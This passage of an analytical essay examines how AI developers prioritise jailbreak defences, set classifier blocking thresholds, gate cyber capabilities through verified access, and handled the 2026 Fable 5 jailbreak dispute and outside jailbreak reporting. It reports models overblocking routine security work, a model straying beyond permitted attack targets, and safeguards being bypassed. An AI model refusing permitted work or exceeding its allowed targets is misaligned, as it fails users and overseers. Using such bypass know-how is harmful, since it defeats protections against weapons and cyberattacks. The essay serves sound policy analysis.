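| 6 | 4 | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| 5 | 5 | $6.0 million | $4.0 million | $6.0 million |

The best plan makes the two routes equally attractive to an attacker. A defender that protected only the more damaging route would close it completely but still lose $8 million through the other.

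A defender cannot reduce the damage below what an attacker could do by a route outside the defender's control. Suppose the attacker could also do $6 million of damage with a rival's model. Putting five engineers on route 1 and two and a half on route 2 reduces the possible damage through each to $6 million. Further work on either route would prevent no more damage, because the attacker would use the rival's model, so the defender should move the remaining two and a half engineers to another problem.

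The model fits hosted AI systems in one respect, since attackers can test a safeguard before they commit to a plan. But it assumes that attackers know every route and can use any of them. A fraudster won't start making pathogens just because fraud has become harder, though someone who wants to kill many people might switch from biological to chemical weapons if they have the skills. A defender can therefore group routes that the same attackers could use. Within a group, it should strengthen the weakest route first. To set priorities between groups, it can compare the harm averted per engineer, as in the budget example.

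Airport police also randomize their patrols, so an attacker who knows the plan still can't know where they will be on a given day. Randomizing is less useful for a classifier, which can check every request, but it helps with human review, which can't. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's later report of August 2026, the blogger thezvi (2026) argues that a random share of all work by AI agents inside the company should be checked, so that no kind of activity is completely safe from detection.

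Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) includes a protection that works even when attackers switch models, in which developers give governments and other organisations information and tools for their own defences. In the budget example, if the engineers on A shared a fix that also stopped attackers on the rival's model, they would again avert $4.0 million instead of $2.0 million, and A would regain its place in the plan.

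### How much protection is worth buying?

The budget example fixes the number of engineers at ten, but a developer also has to decide how many to employ. Suppose five engineers cost $1.5 million a year. In the original table, the first group of five on each exposure averts more than $1.5 million of expected loss, and the second group averts less. The developer should therefore employ 15 engineers, five on each exposure. It would spend $4.5 million to avert $10.6 million of expected loss and accept the remaining $9.4 million.

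In a 2002 paper, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland studied two broad families of formulas for how spending on security reduces the chance of a breach. They found that, in both, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss.

In one of the families, each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If the expected loss without protection is E, the loss after spending z is

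E × e^(−kz)

where k measures how effective the spending is. The firm should stop when the last dollar averts exactly one dollar of loss. That happens at

z = ln(kE) ÷ k

As a share of E, this is ln(kE) ÷ (kE), which is never more than 1/e whatever the values of k and E.

Suppose the expected loss is $10 million. The right amount to spend depends on how much each $1 million achieves.

| Each $1 million removes | Best spending | Share of expected loss |
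|---|---|---|
| 50% of the remaining risk | $2.8 million | 28% |
| 20% | $3.6 million | 36% |
| 5% | Nothing | 0% |

In the last row, even the first $1 million averts only $500,000 in losses. An exposure can therefore be so hard to protect that no spending on it is worthwhile. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a firm may do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information than on the most vulnerable information.

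Several of the model's assumptions fit jailbreaks badly. One is that attackers don't react to the defence, so the model leaves out switching. The model also excludes catastrophic losses, which rules out exposures like A. Its formulas have smoothly diminishing returns, and other researchers have constructed cases with different formulas in which a firm should spend more than 37%.

For AI policy, the rule's most important assumption is that the firm bears the whole loss. Suppose a jailbreak creates an expected loss of $100 million, but only $1 million would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers. The rule would cap spending at about $370,000 if the developer counted only its own loss, and at about $37 million if it counted everyone's. A developer that follows its financial interest may therefore spend far too little, even if it applies the rule correctly.

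### When layers multiply and when they fail together

Defenders usually buy several safeguards for the same exposure, and the value of each depends on the others. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share that each layer misses. With no correlation, the layers multiply and 1% of attacks get through. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 3.7%. With perfect correlation it is 10%, and the second layer adds nothing.

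Layers of defence are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different information. A classifier checks what a user writes and an identity check verifies who the user is, so wording that gets past the classifier has no effect on the identity check. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably miss some of the same attacks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing layers separately and together, because layers that work well alone can still create a weakness when combined.

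Attackers can also adapt to the layers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that a layered defence that had blocked every attempt by a standard attack on one set of harmful requests failed 71% of the time against an attack designed for layered systems. A developer that tests its layers only against ordinary attacks may therefore greatly overestimate how independent they are against a skilled attacker.

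A shared fault can disable several layers without any attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, one software setting switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biological requests on the platforms Anthropic's contractors used. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the conversations, and staff read the flagged ones that hadn't come from its own teams or from deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic said the discovery of the fault made it more likely that other such gaps existed.

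Extra layers of defence can't compensate for a fault that disables all of them at once. Suppose one setting switches off every layer for 1% of requests, and each layer otherwise misses 10% of attacks, independently of the others. With two layers, about 2% of attacks get through. A third lowers this to 1.1%, and further layers can't bring it below 1%. At that point, an engineer who checks that the safeguards are running everywhere will prevent more harm than one who builds another classifier.

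### Anthropic's first priority

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the stronger safeguards it puts on models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required such models to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. In the 2025 report, Anthropic interpreted this to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected a stricter reading that would have covered every path, because the burden could be disproportionate to the benefit.

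Anthropic reasoned that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would therefore need a jailbreak that worked on most questions in the field. It treated publicly available universal jailbreaks as the main threat, because at the time anyone could easily find one for most models. It considered six other possibilities less likely:

- An attacker discovers a universal jailbreak alone.
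- An attacker buys one.
- An attacker exploits an exemption meant for trusted users.
- An attacker steals the model's weights for private use.
- A thief makes a stolen model widely available.
- An attacker gets enough help from questions that look harmless.

The report predicted that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. With access on only one day in ten, an attacker who needs the result of each experiment before asking the next question may take up to ten times as long, but one who can ask everything in one sitting needs only a single day. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards give less protection against weapons that need only a little guidance, although it thinks such threats are less likely.

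Experience has supported part of the plan. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak of the classifiers it had introduced in May 2025, but fixing the ones testers reported privately had taken longer than it hoped. It had also raised the top reward for a universal jailbreak from $26,000 to $45,000 and put less effort into offline monitoring because the results had rarely led to useful action.

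In 2025, Anthropic thought a lone attacker was unlikely to find a universal jailbreak well before the many people searching for rewards. A later result weakens that assumption. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that its automated attack system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. Each comparison covered one question, so this doesn't show that the system found universal jailbreaks. But an attacker with similar tools could need much less time than Anthropic assumed, and the private route may now deserve a larger share of the budget.

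### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set priorities

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation for managing its most serious risks. By August, the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

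OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes alongside those of other companies. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. It reaches "Critical" if it could open a new kind of route to such harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI therefore allocates defensive effort according to what a model can do, before anyone has found a jailbreak.

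Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability thresholds. Like several other companies' policies, it lets the developer judge a new model's risk against what rivals' models already allow. But it notes that Google's safeguards will protect society effectively only if other developers adopt similar ones.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
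| Main fields | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| Test for misuse safeguards | Individuals and small teams don't become significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk is acceptable, and safeguards are proportionate to it |

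All three companies include biological weapons but disagree about what else belongs on the list. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats, although the company runs cyber classifiers. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

The companies also disagree about persuasion. Google's framework covers harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its own in 2025 because it didn't meet the definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service, and watch for violations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi replied that persuasion may need a society-wide response, but that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

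A threshold for severe harm protects work on catastrophes from the daily pressure of complaints. It can also split the budget between a team for catastrophes and a team for ordinary misuse. In the example, if the catastrophe team had ten engineers and could work only on A, its last five would avert $1.0 million. The same five would avert $3.6 million on C if nobody on the other team were working on it. A developer can catch such mismatches by asking each team every year how much less harm it would avert if five of its engineers moved to the other team.

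## How much harmless use is it worth blocking?

Every classifier blocks some harmless requests, and a developer can usually stop more attacks by accepting more of these mistakes. The developer therefore has to decide how sure it must be that a request is harmless before the model answers. How sure it should be depends on how much damage could result from answering a harmful request.

### When to block

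Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has a probability p of being harmful. Answering a harmful request does an amount of harm H, and answering a harmless one brings a benefit B. On average, an answer does p × H of harm and (1 − p) × B of good, so the developer should block when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B ÷ (B + H)

If H is 999 times B, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%. The developer should then block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

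| Harm compared with benefit | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 999 times as large | 0.1% |
| 999,999 times as large | 0.0001% |

Answers that might help someone make a pathogen belong near the bottom of this table, where wide blocking makes sense, and insulting poems belong near the top. If an insulting poem does about as much harm as an ordinary poem does good, the model should write it unless the user is more likely than not to be malicious.

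Both H and B depend on what happens after a block. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, a weaker model answers it instead. If Fable 5's answer would be worth $10 to the user and the weaker model's is worth $8, the block costs the user only $2. If H, the extra harm Fable 5 could do compared with the weaker model, is $9,990, the threshold is 0.02%, compared with 0.1% if the user got no answer. A good fallback therefore makes wider blocking easier to justify.

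### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a model receives ten million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful requests and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. When what a test looks for is very rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real catches.

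The classifier blocks about 505 harmless answers for each harmful one it stops, so it is still worth running if H is 999 times B, but not if H is only 100 times B. Better classifiers block fewer harmless answers for each harmful one they stop. Anthropic's 2026 successor to its Constitutional Classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, ten million requests would lead to about 5,000 blocks.

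A safety margin can be worthwhile on average even when the last increase in it is not. Suppose the developer widens the margin until the classifier catches all 100 harmful requests, and the false-positive rate rises to 2%. The classifier now blocks about 200,000 harmless requests, an average of 2,000 for each harmful one, but catching the last harmful request alone meant blocking 150,000 of them. Widening the margin that far makes sense only if H is more than 150,000 times B.

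### Fable 5's four cyber categories

Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity request follow much the same reasoning, although the company doesn't put numbers on them.

| Category | Examples | Aim | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all | Attackers gain far more than defenders |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block for now | Professionals do this daily, but only context separates them from criminals |
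| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction | Use leans towards defence, but the blocks catch some riskier requests |
| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, log analysis, incident response | Allow | Little or no chance of abuse |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques in the prohibited category, such as evading antivirus software, to test their own systems. It blocks these techniques anyway because they could do so much harm and often appear in real attacks.

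The high-risk category is harder because H and B are both large. A penetration tester breaks into a system with its owner's permission, but may send a model the same request as an attacker would. The classifier can't determine from the request whether the owner gave permission. Anthropic plans to keep blocking this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

Safeguards can allow finding a flaw but block exploiting it. Anthropic cites a long-held view among security professionals that defenders gain more from published flaws than attackers do. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or by studying the fix, so Anthropic blocks the automatic writing of exploits.

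The safety margin covers a large part of the low-risk category and some benign requests. A wide margin lets a developer make safeguards strong without making them precise, and Anthropic had a reason to make it unusually wide for Fable 5. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had the safeguards needed to release such a model generally, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge.

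It also limits what minor jailbreaks can reach, a benefit that the blocking rule leaves out because it considers one request at a time.

### Complaints from security researchers

Many security researchers found the margin too wide. In SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said Fable 5 rejected anything loosely connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, of the security start-up Tolmo, reported that merely asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine incident-response and forensic work to the weaker Opus 4.8.

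Secure coding and incident response are both in the benign category that Anthropic later published, so these blocks were mistakes by its own standard. Anthropic had expected some mistakes, and admitted in its launch post that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, also thought they were a little too trigger-happy.

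Suiche nevertheless defended the general approach in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), arguing that a developer should start by catching too many people and relax the safeguards over time. The blocking rule supports him if the developer is unsure about H at launch, because the developer can undo a wrong refusal by answering later but can't take back a dangerous answer.

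### What the published figures measure

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 would fall back to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Varin Khera, of the security company SECStrike.ai, called this a false-positive rate of roughly 5% in SecurityWeek and said his own tests had produced many more wrong blocks. But the share of sessions with a fallback is different from a false-positive rate, because some fallbacks are correct and a session may contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and each affected session had one fallback, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would affect 0.25% of requests.

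The rate for security staff can also be much higher than the average over all users. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 sessions are security work, and the classifier interrupts all of them along with 20 of the other 970. The overall rate is 5%, but the rate is 100% for security work and about 2% for everything else. So even if Anthropic's figure is right, Khera could be right to complain that the safeguards lock professionals out when they most need the model.

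Public tests don't fill this gap. In its safety index, Artificial Analysis gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones. That weighting is reasonable because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. For the same reason, a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles requests from penetration testers.

### How Anthropic narrowed the blocks

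A developer can reduce false positives by moving the boundary for what it blocks, which also lets more harmful requests through, or by training a classifier that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more accurately. The second option adds no risk but takes skilled people's time.

Anthropic's cybersecurity change in September was partly of the first kind. Anthropic attributed part of the 60% drop in blocks with Fable 5.1 to a decision to let the model look for software flaws, so some requests that used to trigger the classifier are now allowed. Fable 5.1 still hands off requests for penetration testing, exploit writing, and searches for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code isn't available.

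The biology change in August relied more on better training. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of allowed and blocked content to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment before retraining the classifier. This was difficult because medical research can look like weapons research. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine also means growing the pathogen it protects against.

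The 85% drop in biology fallbacks came mostly from everyday health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks in Fable 5, so professional researchers gained much less. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say how often it misses such research. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

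### Sorting users instead of requests

If a classifier can't tell a penetration tester from an attacker, the developer can check who is asking. The value of p for the same request then depends on who sends it. Suppose attackers send 5% of all requests to write an exploit, but only 0.01% of those that come from accounts verified as professional. With a threshold of 0.1%, the model should help verified professionals and refuse everyone else.

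In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. By May, OpenAI's programme offered three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them on requests about one published flaw. The ordinary model refused to write a demonstration attack. The version for verified defenders wrote one but refused to run it against a live system. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which required stronger verification, would run it.

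GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from the ordinary model mainly in being more permissive. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November to a small group of approved customers, also outperforms the ordinary GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

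In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations that secure important software access to its Mythos models. *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, describes the three tiers Anthropic created in October when it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program. The first is for defensive work such as analysing flaws. The second adds simulated attacks but limits tasks that could cause mass damage. The third is for a few organisations that test the protections of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank payments, and Anthropic vets new applicants with the US government.

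### Stolen accounts and false permission

An attacker who steals a verified account, or already works for a verified company, doesn't need a jailbreak to use the model with reduced safeguards. Suppose a programme has 10,000 accounts and an attacker steals one. If the attacker sends ten times as many requests as an ordinary member, about 0.1% of the programme's requests are harmful, which is the threshold for blocking if H is 999 times B. H may also be larger for a specialised model like GPT-6 Cyber than for an ordinary one.

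Developers have added protections against theft. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive models to have phishing-resistant login methods, and organisations can confirm that they have their own. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that programs can by default connect to the new model only from approved networks, so a stolen password alone may not be enough. Members of Anthropic's programme accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Of these measures, only monitoring offers much protection against a dishonest employee.

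Knowing who someone is also doesn't establish what they have permission to attack. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher sets, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. When given a hard assignment surrounded by easy but forbidden targets, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. The training protects outsiders from a model that strays, but not from a verified user who names someone else's system as the target.

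A developer can limit the damage by keeping the worst requests blocked for almost everyone, so that it relies on verification only for work that many honest professionals do. In May, OpenAI still blocked verified defenders from getting help with stealing passwords or spreading malware. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that applicants to Anthropic's earlier programme couldn't unlock prohibited uses through the ordinary application.

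### Who gets left out?

Checking identities favours organisations that are easy to check. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricted access gives large companies a useful head start but leaves out the independent maintainers of the free software those companies depend on. Anthropic's programme is open only to paying customers (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), and only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out in September.

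A flaw in shared software can expose every company that uses it, so this inequality weakens defence for large companies too. AI developers have tried to reduce it. Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. OpenAI is also giving more individual researchers early access to GPT-6 Astra for defensive work. Free scans avoid part of the verification problem, because the AI developer keeps control of the model and gives the maintainer only the results. But a volunteer who receives 200 reports still has to check them and fix the flaws.

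### Does overblocking weaken defence?

Some critics think that blocking security work makes everyone less safe. Katie Moussouris argued that the government's restrictions on Fable 5 harmed US cyber defence because the disputed behaviour was ordinary code repair. Willison (2026) agreed, pointing out that coding models exist partly to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs.

This objection changes the value of B, which so far has included only the benefit to the user. A repaired flaw also protects everyone else who runs the software. Suppose that a harmless security request is worth $1 to the user and H is $999, so the threshold is 0.1%. If one in 10,000 harmless requests leads to a repair that prevents a $1 million attack, each harmless request is worth another $100 on average. B is then $101, and the threshold rises to about 9%. A developer that counted only the benefit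 to its users would wrongly block requests whose chance of being harmful falls between those two thresholds.

If a weaker model does a job as well as a stronger one, blocking the stronger one hardly hinders attackers. Anthropic could argue that it hardly hinders legitimate users either, because they still get help from the weaker model. In Anthropic's tests of the disputed Fable 5 technique, Opus 4.8 found the same flaws. For harder work, the difference between models can be large. OpenAI's researchers wrote exploits for more than five times as many Linux flaws with GPT-6 Cyber as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, though the studies may have differed in other ways too. Defenders without access to the best models probably miss flaws they could have repaired.

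Finding more flaws doesn't help until someone repairs them. Glasswing partners found more than 129,000 between April and July, including 33,000 rated high-risk, yet Anthropic wrote in October that cyber risk had not fallen enough. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to confirm each report, write a fix and get people to install it. The objection is therefore strongest for help with repairs, log analysis and incident response, which defenders need most and attackers gain little from. It is weaker for writing exploits, although defenders do use exploits to check that a fix works. Fable 5.1 allows flaw-finding and reserves exploit writing for verified users, which fits this evidence better than Fable 5's boundary did.

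Overblocking in biology can also lead to deaths, by slowing research on drugs and vaccines. Yet a pandemic could do far more damage than most cyberattacks, so a much lower threshold for blocking is reasonable in biology. Giving verified scientists access could recover some of the lost research. Anthropic set up a separate programme for life scientists with the US government, but by September it had enrolled only the first participants.

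## Who should decide how severe a jailbreak is, and how fast must it be fixed?

A severity rating is useful only if the people who must act on it trust whoever assigned it. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed so strongly about one jailbreak that a model available to hundreds of millions of people went offline for almost three weeks. They had no agreed scale for rating the jailbreak or process for deciding who was right.

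### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model's safeguards and found a way past them. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the matter then reached the government almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on Thursday during a call with White House officials about another subject. They urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

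Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. on Friday officials gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

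The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the use of such a letter on AI models unprecedented. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

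Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, the department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the little that still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

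*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. These terms are vague, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore couldn't learn much from the outcome about how to avoid a similar order.

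### The government's reasons

Officials believed that the technique exposed dangerous abilities. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded users could remove Fable 5's guardrails. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

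Officials also complained that Anthropic hadn't taken their request for a fix seriously enough, although they had told it that this launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything, and say that officials gave no details on the first call.

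The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the June order to the same worry. According to Nolan, Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. Such use would be a strong reason to act quickly, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

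### What outsiders made of the jailbreak

Anthropic argued that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight other models it tried could reproduce the one exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, supports this. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested the technique on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Neither test shows whether the technique would help someone find unknown flaws in real software. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she isn't obviously partial to Anthropic.

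She was less reliable on whether Anthropic could fix the problem. She wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic did block the technique, but the new classifier interrupts more harmless coding and debugging, which is the drawback she had predicted.

More than 100 security experts also demanded that the government reverse the order (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the demand is weak evidence about the jailbreak, though it is good evidence that defenders valued the models.

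### Facts and thresholds

Some of these disagreements were about what had happened, and others were about how bad things must be before a government takes a model offline.

| Disputed point | Government's side | Anthropic's side | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the technique unlocked | Mythos's dangerous cyber abilities | Routine work that weaker models can do | Fact |
| How Anthropic responded | It dismissed the problem and refused to fix it | It never refused and got no details at first | Fact |
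| Whether the government accepted the launch | Anthropic failed to honour the executive order | Officials explicitly approved it | Mostly fact |
| When to withdraw a model | When someone gets past the safeguards of a model this capable | Not for one narrow jailbreak | Threshold |
| How strong safeguards must be | Reportedly, impossible to bypass | Strong enough to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive | Threshold |

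Testers could check the first point by giving other models the same task, as Anthropic did. CAISI, the government's testing centre, also examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and, by Anthropic's account, agrees that both were extraordinarily strong. These results are fairly good evidence that Amazon's demonstration showed nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made the model do, which may have worried the NSA. Press reports give the NSA's conclusion but don't describe its tests, so outsiders can't tell whether that was its concern.

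The two sides would have disagreed on the fourth point even if they had agreed on the facts. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. An official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because none had passed the level set by Mythos. Unlike Anthropic, the official was judging the model rather than the jailbreak. On this view, even a minor jailbreak of a very capable model is a warning, because the next one may unlock more of what the model can do.

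Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts that officials demanded guardrails nobody can bypass. That demand would have kept Fable 5 offline permanently if officials had meant it literally, but they accepted guardrails that fell short of it.

A dispute about facts may look like a dispute about thresholds. Suppose that suspending a model costs its users $10 million a day. Leaving it online causes an expected $100 million of harm a day if the jailbreak exposes the model's most dangerous abilities, and no harm otherwise. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is above 10%. An official who thinks the chance is 20% and a company that thinks it is 1% will reach opposite decisions, even though they accept the same threshold.

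Better evidence could resolve that disagreement quickly. If testers needed one day to run the task on other models, a one-day pause would cost users $10 million, compared with $180 million for 18 days. A short suspension can be reasonable even if the alarm turns out to be false, provided that someone both sides trust starts testing at once.

### Companies that grade their own failures

Anthropic had a lot to lose from a high rating for the Amazon jailbreak. Every developer has a similar conflict of interest when an outsider reports a jailbreak. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised how companies handled these reports. Both have found universal jailbreaks and tried to report them, so they have first-hand experience as well as an interest in better treatment for people who report jailbreaks.

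They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

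OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign a secrecy agreement, and the company then grades their findings against a rubric they can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Someone who isn't accepted, or won't sign, has no safe way to report such a jailbreak directly to the company.

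Researchers may also worry about getting into trouble. Trying to get harmful answers out of a model violates developers' usage policies, and the legal protections companies offer people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers have reasons to underrate the jailbreaks reported to them. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. In 2024, legal scholars warned that fear of lawsuits could also deter developers from documenting risks, because the documents might later help a victim prove negligence. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it backed away from the bill after public criticism.

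These incentives don't prove that developers' ratings are too low. FAR.AI reports that developers dispute its severity ratings, but an outside tester may also overrate its own discoveries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, and publishing how often a company's leadership overrules that expert. Random checks by an outside panel would also help detect habitual underrating, because researchers won't appeal every bad rating. If one in ten of a company's ratings were too low, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time.

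### Reasons for secrecy

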